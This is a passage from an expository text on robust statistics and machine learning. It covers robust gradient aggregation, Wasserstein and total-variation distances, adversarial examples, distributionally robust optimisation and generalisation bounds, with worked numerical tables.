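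Filtering detects this attack easily, because the variance in the attack's direction is about 900. It also takes little computation when there are far more weights than machines, because it can find the top direction from the 100 by 100 table of inner products between gradients. But 100 gradients are too few for the theory above. By chance, 100 clean gradients with 10,000 entries would have a variance of about 121 in some direction, instead of 1, so an attacker can hide a smaller shift in that noise. The honest machines' average already has a random error of about 10 at each step. That error tends to cancel over many steps, but a small shift in the same direction at every step accumulates.

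The best rate in Oliveira and colleagues' 2026 results on reweighting requires a known covariance or the same variance in every direction. The gradients of a real network are unlikely to satisfy either condition, so the extra term √(ε‖Σ‖), which depends on the variance in the noisiest direction, would probably apply.

Machines may also differ in reliability. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, name distributed learning as one motivation for studying data in which each observation has its own known probability of being corrupt. They show that a simple rule often works about as well as any: choose a threshold t, discard every source with a corruption rate above t, and apply a robust mean to the rest. The threshold should minimise

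d/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of observations with a corruption rate of at most t. Suppose 1,000 observations have a rate of 1% and 100,000 have a rate of 20%.

| Number of variables d | Criterion using only the 1,000 cleaner observations | Criterion using all 101,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0400 |
| 100 | 0.1001 | 0.0410 |

Discarding 99% of the data is best with one variable, but with 100 variables the rule keeps everything because the cleaner observations are too few. For normal data with many variables, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove the rule optimal only up to a factor of √d in the squared error, so a different weighting might do considerably better. Their experiments used small synthetic data sets, not networks.

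All these rules rely on honest gradients being similar, which they may not be when machines hold different kinds of data. If only one of ten phones contains text in Welsh, the weights used only for Welsh get a gradient of zero from the other nine. The median of the ten values is then zero, so the network never learns Welsh. A filter may discard that phone's gradient for the same reason it discarded the four people from Turkey.

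Conversely, robust aggregation cannot help when the bad data are spread evenly across machines. If every machine receives its share of 250 poisoned documents, every machine computes a slightly wrong gradient, so the server has no majority of correct gradients to rely on.

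## Perturbed inputs and shifted distributions

Robust methods assume that most observations are correct, an assumption that also fails when every observation is slightly wrong. If an instrument reads 0.05 too high, all nine readings are wrong and the contamination fraction is 100%, yet the error does almost no harm. The size of such errors therefore needs a measure other than the contamination fraction.

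### Two distances between distributions

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, however far it moves. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the observations have to move.

| Change to the nine readings | Total variation | Wasserstein | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median |
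|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 typed as 103 | 0.11 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Every reading 0.05 too high | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Blanchet and colleagues explain that total variation and the Wasserstein distance both measure what it takes to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. Total variation counts how much probability must move, regardless of how far. The Wasserstein distance also weights each move by its length.

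Most classical theory concerns changes that are small in total variation and happen before the analyst fits a model, but either kind of change can also happen afterwards.

| | Before fitting | In use |
|---|---|---|
| A few observations change without limit | Misprints, poisoned documents | A sensor that occasionally fails |
| Every observation changes slightly | Rounding, a drifting instrument | Adversarial examples |

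An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, Lai and Bayraktar (2018) describe the typical case, an altered image that misleads a neural network although a person would hardly notice the change. The usual limit on the size of the change applies to each input separately. A Wasserstein limit is looser because it restricts only the average change, so an attacker can alter some inputs a lot and others not at all.

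### A linear model with perfect coefficients

Robust estimation does not protect a model against adversarial examples, and a linear model is enough to prove it. Let the prediction be Σβ_j x_j, and let an attacker change each input by at most r. The prediction changes by

Σβ_j δ_j ≤ Σ|β_j||δ_j| ≤ r Σ|β_j|,

where δ_j is the change to input j. The attacker reaches this limit by raising every input with a positive coefficient by r and lowering every input with a negative one by r. With 100 coefficients of 1 and r = 0.1, the prediction moves by 10.

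The calculation does not depend on how the analyst estimated the coefficients. If the true coefficients are all 1, a better estimator brings the worst change closer to 10, and a perfect robust estimator would give exactly 10, even from badly contaminated data.

Nor does robustness to altered inputs imply robust estimation, as the least squares line through the nine readings showed earlier.

The attack works because many small changes add up. If the 100 inputs are independent with standard deviation 1, the prediction has a standard deviation of 10. An attacker who changes each input by 0.1 can move the prediction by 10, a full standard deviation, while random changes of +0.1 or −0.1 mostly cancel and move it by only about 1. If the model classifies cases by the sign of the prediction and the inputs are normal, the random changes alter the class of about 3% of cases, while an attacker can alter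 the class of 68%. The same effect let bad observations with unremarkable values shift 10,000 separate medians at once.

Whether the change of 10 is an error depends on what the attacker changed. If the inputs are concentrations and the attacker alters the concentrations themselves, the response also changes by 10 and the model is right. The model is wrong if only the recorded values have changed. For images, researchers usually assume that a change too small to notice does not change the correct label.

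### Attacks on the whole sample

Lai and Bayraktar apply the idea of small changes everywhere to the training data. Their attacker sees the whole sample and may alter every value, within a budget. Suppose the budget limits the root-mean-square change to η. To first order, changing reading i by Δ_i moves the estimate by c_iΔ_i, where c_i is the derivative of the estimate with respect to that reading. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

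|Σ c_iΔ_i| ≤ √(Σc_i²) √(ΣΔ_i²) ≤ η √(nΣc_i²),

and the attacker reaches the limit by making each Δ_i proportional to c_i. Lai and Bayraktar call the largest possible change in the estimate, divided by η as η goes to zero, the adversarial influence function. Here it equals √(nΣc_i²).

If all readings rise by the same amount, a location estimate rises by that amount too, so the c_i add to 1 and the adversarial influence function is at least 1. The mean attains this minimum because each of its c_i is 1/n. The median of nine readings has c_i = 1 for the middle reading and 0 for the rest, so its value is √9 = 3. For Huber's estimator, the value is √(1/β), where β is the share of readings within the cut-off. Six of the nine readings lie within the cut-off of 0.199 used earlier, so the value is 1.22.

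The ranking depends on what the budget limits.

| Estimator | Average change limited | Root-mean-square change limited | Largest change limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the middle seven | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1 |
| Huber, cut-off 0.199 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Median | 9 | 3 | 1 |

An attacker who can move each reading by at most η can harm all four estimators equally. The median does badly only when the attacker can concentrate the allowed change on the middle reading.

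These values describe tiny budgets, but the mean keeps its advantage for large ones if the budget limits the average change. The misprint moved one reading by 92.7 and did not affect the median. If an attacker instead uses the same total change of 92.7 to raise the five highest readings to a common value of 28.7, the median moves by 18.7, while the mean moves by 10.3 as before. The median's breakdown point offers no protection because the attacker has altered five of the nine readings.

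The mean has an infinite gross-error sensitivity γ*, so Lai and Bayraktar look for the ψ with the smallest adversarial influence among those whose γ* stays below a bound. For normal data, the slope of the best ψ falls gradually to zero on either side of the centre, whereas the slope of Huber's ψ drops suddenly at the cut-off. If γ* may be at most 1.61σ and the budget limits the root-mean-square change, their formula gives an adversarial influence of 1.095 for the best ψ and 1.114 for Huber's. This gain is small, so an analyst who already uses Huber's estimator has little reason to switch.

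### Resilience for small changes everywhere

Zhu and colleagues use one argument for both distances. For total variation, it is the resilience argument used for robust means, in which deleting a small share of each distribution makes the two identical. Deletion fails when every reading moves by 0.05, because the two samples may then have no values in common.

Zhu and colleagues solve this by replacing deletion with a harmless kind of movement. Deleting a few points has the same effect on the mean as moving them to the mean of the rest, so the researchers call a change "friendly" if every point moves only towards the new mean. If two distributions are within a Wasserstein distance η of each other, friendly changes of size at most η can turn both into the same midpoint distribution.

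For example, the samples 9, 10, 12 and 10, 10, 13 have the midpoint 10, 10, 12, whose mean is 10.67. Raising the 9 to 10 turns the first sample into the midpoint, and lowering the 13 to 12 does the same for the second. Both changes move a point towards 10.67. In general, each point moves from its value in one sample towards its value in the other and stops where it is closest to the midpoint's mean.

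The mean does not need this argument, because changes with an average size of ε move it by at most ε. Variances are harder because an adversary can move a share δ of the data by a distance ε/δ, which keeps the average change at ε but adds about δ(ε/δ)² = ε²/δ to the variance. This amount grows without limit as δ shrinks. With ε = 0.05, moving 1% of the data by 5 adds 0.25, and moving 0.01% by 500 adds 25.

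Zhu and colleagues define generalised resilience for this problem by applying friendly changes to the squared values in each direction. A distribution is resilient if no friendly change of a given size alters the average square in any direction by more than ρ. If two resilient distributions are close enough, their average squares differ by at most 2ρ. The analyst can therefore use the average squares of any resilient distribution near the observed data.

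The size of ρ depends on the tails. Suppose the average fourth power is at most 1 in every direction. A share δ of the data at distance t contributes δt⁴ to that average, so δt⁴ is at most 1. Moving these points to the centre uses δt of the budget ε, so δt is at most ε. When both quantities reach their limits, t = ε^(−1/3), and the average square falls by δt² = ε^(2/3), or about 0.14 for ε = 0.05. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error is of this order in large samples.

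When the number of variables d is large, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size n and its population shrinks only like n^(−1/d). Halving it for 100 variables takes about 10³⁰ times as much data. Zhu and colleagues use a weaker distance, which compares only the averages of linear functions and of functions that are zero up to a threshold and linear beyond it. The data required then grows polynomially with d rather than exponentially.

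They also give estimators for linear regression under both distances. These estimators protect the coefficients against bad training data, but a model with 100 correct coefficients, all equal to 1, is still vulnerable to the attack on its inputs.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

To protect a model in use, one has to change what training minimises. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the parameters θ with the smallest worst-case expected loss,

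min_θ max_Q E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)],

where Q ranges over all distributions within some distance of the training data.

In one version, the adversary may only reweight the training examples. Let Z be the factor by which an example's weight changes, so that Z averages 1, and suppose the average of (Z − 1)² is at most s². The expected loss rises by the average of (Z − 1)(ℓ − ℓ̄), where ℓ̄ is the mean loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst-case loss is at most

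ℓ̄ + s √Var(ℓ),

and the adversary reaches this by making Z − 1 proportional to ℓ − ℓ̄, provided no weight becomes negative. Examples with large losses therefore get more weight, whereas a redescending loss gives them less.

Blanchet and colleagues trace the difference to the order of events. In robust statistics, the statistician sees the corrupted data first and can try to undo the damage, which suggests minimising over θ and over the possible clean distributions:

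min_θ min_Q E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)].

In distributionally robust optimisation, the statistician must choose θ before the distribution changes, so a cautious statistician chooses it with the worst change in mind.

Okuno (2024), in *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression*, calls the two approaches optimistic and pessimistic. Huber's loss is optimistic in this sense. Suppose the analyst may correct each residual r by any amount u, at a price of k per unit. The smallest value of

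½(r − u)² + k|u|

is r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, because no correction is worth its price, and k|r| − k²/2 otherwise. This is exactly Huber's loss. A pessimist would instead let an adversary add up to τ to each residual, which turns the squared loss r² into (|r| + τ)².

The median also has an optimistic form, which Blanchet and colleagues take from work by Jiang and Xie. This form minimises Σw_i(x_i − θ)² over θ and positive weights w_i, subject to Σ1/w_i = n². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best weights for a given θ reduce the sum to (Σ|x_i − θ|)²/n², which the median minimises.

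### Opposite treatment of the misprint

Two methods can estimate the centre θ of the nine readings, with 103 in place of 10.3, using squared loss. The optimistic method, least trimmed squares, leaves out the k readings that fit worst. The pessimistic method lets an adversary leave out the k readings that fit best. In both, the weights come from the same set, in which no reading has a weight above 1/(9 − k).

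| Readings left out | Optimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| 1 | 9.96 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 10.01 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 10.05 | 25.4 |

The optimistic estimate discards the reading of 103 at once, and the pessimistic estimate gives it more weight as k grows. Which is more accurate depends on where the 103 came from. The next table compares their average squared errors on future readings for k = 3.

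| Estimate | The 103 was a misprint, and future readings resemble the clean nine | The 103 was genuine, and one future reading in six is like it |
|---|---|---|
| 10.05 | 0.04 | 1,440 |
| 25.4 | 237 | 1,205 |

The same nine numbers could include a genuine, enormous insurance claim or a laboratory typing error. Pessimism is reasonable for the insurer but not for the laboratory, so the choice has to be based on knowledge of how the data arose.

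The same choice arises with small groups, such as the four people from Turkey whom the filter removed from the genetic data. Blanchet and colleagues report an argument that reweighting can help such groups, because the adversary gives more weight to a minority on which the model does badly. But the adversary also gives more weight to mislabelled examples if the model does badly on them, so this protection requires fairly clean data.

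Okuno describes the two strategies as roughly converse. In his simulations, optimism reduces the bias that outliers cause, and pessimism reduces the variance of the estimates. He sees both as ways to lower the overall error on new data.

### Adversarial training and penalties

In another version of distributionally robust optimisation, the adversary moves the training examples instead of reweighting them. Adversarial training, the usual defence against adversarial examples, is closely related. It fits the model to inputs that an attacker has altered to do the most harm possible within the allowed limit.

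For linear regression the attacker's best move is known. An observation with residual e has a worst-case error of |e| + rΣ|β_j| if each input can change by at most r. If the budget limits only the root-mean-square size of the changes over the data set (measuring each observation's change by its largest entry), a theorem that Blanchet and colleagues present gives the worst-case mean squared error as

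(√MSE + r Σ|β_j|)²,

where MSE is the mean squared error on unaltered data. Minimising this is the same as fitting with a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients, a method called the square-root lasso. Statisticians introduced penalties of this type for other reasons, mainly to prevent overfitting.

The next table shows the results of both formulas for the model with 100 independent standard normal inputs, true coefficients of 1 and noise with standard deviation 1. In each row, all 100 inputs have the same coefficient, and r = 0.1.

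| Coefficient | Mean squared error, unaltered inputs | Worst case, each change limited | Worst case, root-mean-square change limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 117 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 92 | 102 |
| 0 | 101 | 101 | 101 |

A robust estimator is designed to approximate the solution in the first row, which is best if nobody alters the inputs. Adversarial training with a limit on each change would give a coefficient of about 0.5, which reduces the worst-case error by about a fifth but makes the ordinary error 26 times as large. It is therefore designed to estimate something other than the true coefficients, not to estimate them more reliably.

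The best coefficient depends heavily on r. With the root-mean-square limit, it is 0.94 for r = 0.05 but zero for r = 0.1, where the model ignores its inputs. Wang and Wang (2022) explain in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* that if the set of distributions is too small, it may not contain the true one, and the worst-case loss is then not guaranteed to bound the actual loss. If the set is too large, the bound holds but is too loose to indicate the actual loss. As with the contamination fraction ε, the right size depends on something the analyst cannot observe.

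### Robustness and generalisation

A model generalises if its average loss on new examples is close to its average loss on the training examples. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, derive this from a kind of robustness. They call a training method (K, ε)-robust if one can divide the set of possible examples into K cells, fixed in advance, such that any example in the same cell as a training example has a loss within ε of that example's loss. (This ε is a difference in loss, not a contamination fraction.)

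If the loss lies between 0 and M, and the n training examples and the new ones come independently from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the two average losses differ by at most

ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The proof divides the difference into two parts. The first comes from variation within a cell, where the losses on new and training examples are within ε of each other. The second arises because the share of training examples in a cell differs by chance from the cell's true probability. The sum of these chance differences over all cells exceeds the square root with probability at most δ, and each unit of that sum contributes at most M to the difference in loss.

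Suppose a two-class classifier takes inputs between 0 and 1, and changing each input of a training example by up to 0.1 never alters the predicted class. Dividing the input space into cells with sides of 0.1, separately for each class, then gives ε = 0. With d inputs there are 2 × 10^d cells. For 10,000 training examples and δ = 5%, the bound on the difference in error rates is as follows.

| Inputs d | Cells K | Bound |
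|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 1.67 |

Error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is already useless with four inputs, and a small photograph has thousands. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, which means that many fewer cells might be enough, but nobody knows how many.

Xu and Mannor also bound quantiles of the loss. With K = 200 in the same example, the median loss on new examples lies between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of the training losses, to within ε.

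The result concerns only the difference between the two losses. A classifier that always predicts the same class is (2, 0)-robust, with one cell for each class, so its training error is a very good estimate of its error on new data, though both errors may be very high. The theorem also assumes that new examples come from the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee when the distribution shifts.

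Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker notion of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation as the data accumulate. A model can therefore generalise without resisting adversarial examples. The linear model with 100 coefficients of 1 has the same expected error on new data as on old, but an attacker can move its predictions by 10.

Wang and Wang start from the distance between distributions instead. If the set of distributions the adversary may choose from contains the true one, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the true loss. The same holds for a shifted distribution if the set is large enough to include it. They use this limit to explain why penalties, Bayesian methods and distributionally robust optimisation all tend to reduce errors on new data.

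### Testing finished models

Tests with random noise can make a model look safer than it is. For the linear classifier above, 97% of cases would keep their class in such a test, although an attacker could change 68% of them. Most of the testing tools that Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed therefore search for harmful changes. This search is exact for a linear model, but it may miss the worst change for a deep network. Accuracy under the attacks that testers tried is thus an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack, and it can be high because the search was weak.

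Natural shifts require different tests. A new camera, a new hospital or a change of season alters the inputs without anyone choosing the most harmful direction, but the changes may be far larger than an attacker's limit. In the linear model, a fault that adds 20 to one input moves the prediction by 20, twice as far as the worst attack with r = 0.1. Adversarial training with that limit doesn't account for changes of this size, and testing the model with attacks within that limit would not reveal the problem.

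In their 2026 tutorial, Wang and colleagues still describe adversarial training as characteristic of modern robust machine learning. They list worse performance under normal conditions and extra computation among the drawbacks of robustness. They also distinguish robustness from adaptivity. In their example of driving in fog, a robust driver always goes slowly, while an adaptive driver checks the visibility and adjusts the fog lights. Adapting to a natural shift is often possible, since users of a new camera can collect images from it and retrain the model. There is no time to do this when an attacker chooses each change after seeing the finished model.
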